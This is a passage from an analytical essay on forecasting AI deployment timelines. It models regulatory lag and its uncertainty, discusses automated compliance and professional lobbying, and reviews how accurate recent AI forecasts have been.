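For each year that the capability comes early, the expected delay grows by about seven months, so deployment comes less than five months sooner. Good news about AI research should therefore change a deployment forecast much less than it changes a capability forecast. In this case, regulation delays deployment by three years on average but adds little uncertainty, raising the variance only from 4 to 5.1.

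With this kind of feedback, a forecaster who treated the two stages as independent would give too wide a range. If faster progress instead led to looser rules, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be about 14.9 and the standard deviation 3.9 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the capability date and the chance of each rule but still disagree widely about how predictable deployment is.

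Evidence is mixed on whether AI progress leads to stricter or looser regulation. The government's interventions in June 2026 came after models became unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, as one would expect if progress provokes regulation. But officials who worry about China have a reason to loosen rules as AI becomes more valuable. Elections also affect the rules, often for reasons unrelated to AI.

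The example also shows how much the choice of model matters. Each row in the table below uses the same forecasts of technology and politics. Capability dates follow a bell curve, and they are independent of the rules except where the table mentions feedback.

| How the modeller treats regulation | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2029, standard deviation 2 years |
| Probability factor, deadline 2033 | 62% chance of deployment in time, with a regulation factor of 64% |
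| Probability factor, deadline 2040 | More than 99% chance, with a regulation factor close to 100% |
| Fixed lag of three years | 2032, standard deviation 2 years |
| Uncertain lag, no feedback | 2032, standard deviation 3.2 years |
| Uncertain lag, faster progress brings stricter rules | 2032, standard deviation 2.3 years |
| Scenario with the strict rule | 2035, standard deviation 2 years |

The regulation factors of 64% and close to 100% here come from applying the same opinion about politics to different deadlines. A fixed lag gives the right average date but leaves out all the uncertainty about which rule will apply.

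### Whether the lag will stay the same

Each rule in the example causes a fixed delay, but better AI could change how long compliance takes. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper by O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) from the research group LawAI, argues that AI will be able to do much of the work that AI rules require. It could test models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

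Cheaper compliance does not always shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a rule that developers hold back the weights of their best models for six months, and that some safety tests need human testers. Suppose a three-year delay consists of a year of compliance work by the company, a year of official review and a year of compulsory trials. If AI cut the company's work by 80%, the delay would fall to 2.2 years. If the agency also used AI to halve its review, the delay would fall to 1.7 years. Automating more of the paperwork could not bring it below one year, because the trials would still take that long.

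Official work can take up most of the time. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report that American environmental impact statements took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. Federal agencies must prepare these statements, so an applicant with excellent software could still wait years.

They also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only when AI could handle compliance below a set cost. This would protect companies, especially small ones, from expensive rules that came too early. But the start date would depend on the pace of AI progress and on whoever decided that the condition had been met, so companies would find it harder to plan. EU legislators chose fixed dates over a similar conditional start for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

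Better AI could also lengthen the delay, because professions that feel threatened may seek protection. Lawyers who could lose their livelihoods have more reason to lobby than clients who would each save a little money. They might not need a new AI law, because a licensing body could require a qualified person to check and sign every document. AI could still draft the documents, but clients would save much less. But AI companies also have plenty of money to lobby, and many voters would like cheaper legal and medical advice.

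Automated compliance helps only with products that regulators are willing to approve, not with those that a profession has persuaded legislators to ban. A modeller could therefore let the lag shrink each year for products that need approval, and add a separate probability that the law will close some professions to AI. These forces also have opposite effects on the correlation in the worked example. When capabilities arrive early, automated compliance shortens the delay, while a backlash from threatened professions lengthens it.

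### Whether forecasters overrated obstacles

Benjamin Todd scored AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most had been too slow. One possible lesson is that forecasters exaggerate obstacles of every kind, including regulation, and should shorten their deployment timelines.

But a model needs no official permission for much of what Todd scored, such as solving maths problems or writing programs in a test. Todd also gives technical reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and he misjudged how quickly test scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale.

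Forecasts of test scores were sometimes close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

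Revenue is closer to a measure of deployment. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. AI 2027, which described unusually fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Many buyers evidently did not wait for Congress to settle the rules. However, revenue can grow quickly through sales to programmers and office workers, who rarely need a regulator's approval. No one can tell from total revenue whether a hospital, for example, is waiting for a liability rule before it buys.

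Todd's figures show a smaller error in forecasts of AI use at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities more than its use. That fits a long lag between capability and use, but it doesn't show how much of the lag comes from regulation.

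AI 2027 has so far been more accurate about AI progress than about politics. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario also had China bringing its leading AI projects together by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has done so. One scenario is little evidence, but it suggests that forecasters who are good at predicting AI progress should still be less confident about what governments will do.

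A forecaster who accepts Todd's results should therefore move capability dates earlier without shortening the regulatory lag in proportion. In the worked example, if the capability came in 2028 instead of 2029, deployment would come a year earlier with a fixed lag, but only about five months earlier if faster progress led to stricter rules.

Testing whether forecasters overrate regulation would require scoring predictions about regulated uses, such as driverless taxis, medical diagnosis or automated lending. The expert panel's forecast for driverless ride-hailing in 2030 is one such prediction, but nobody can score it for another four years.
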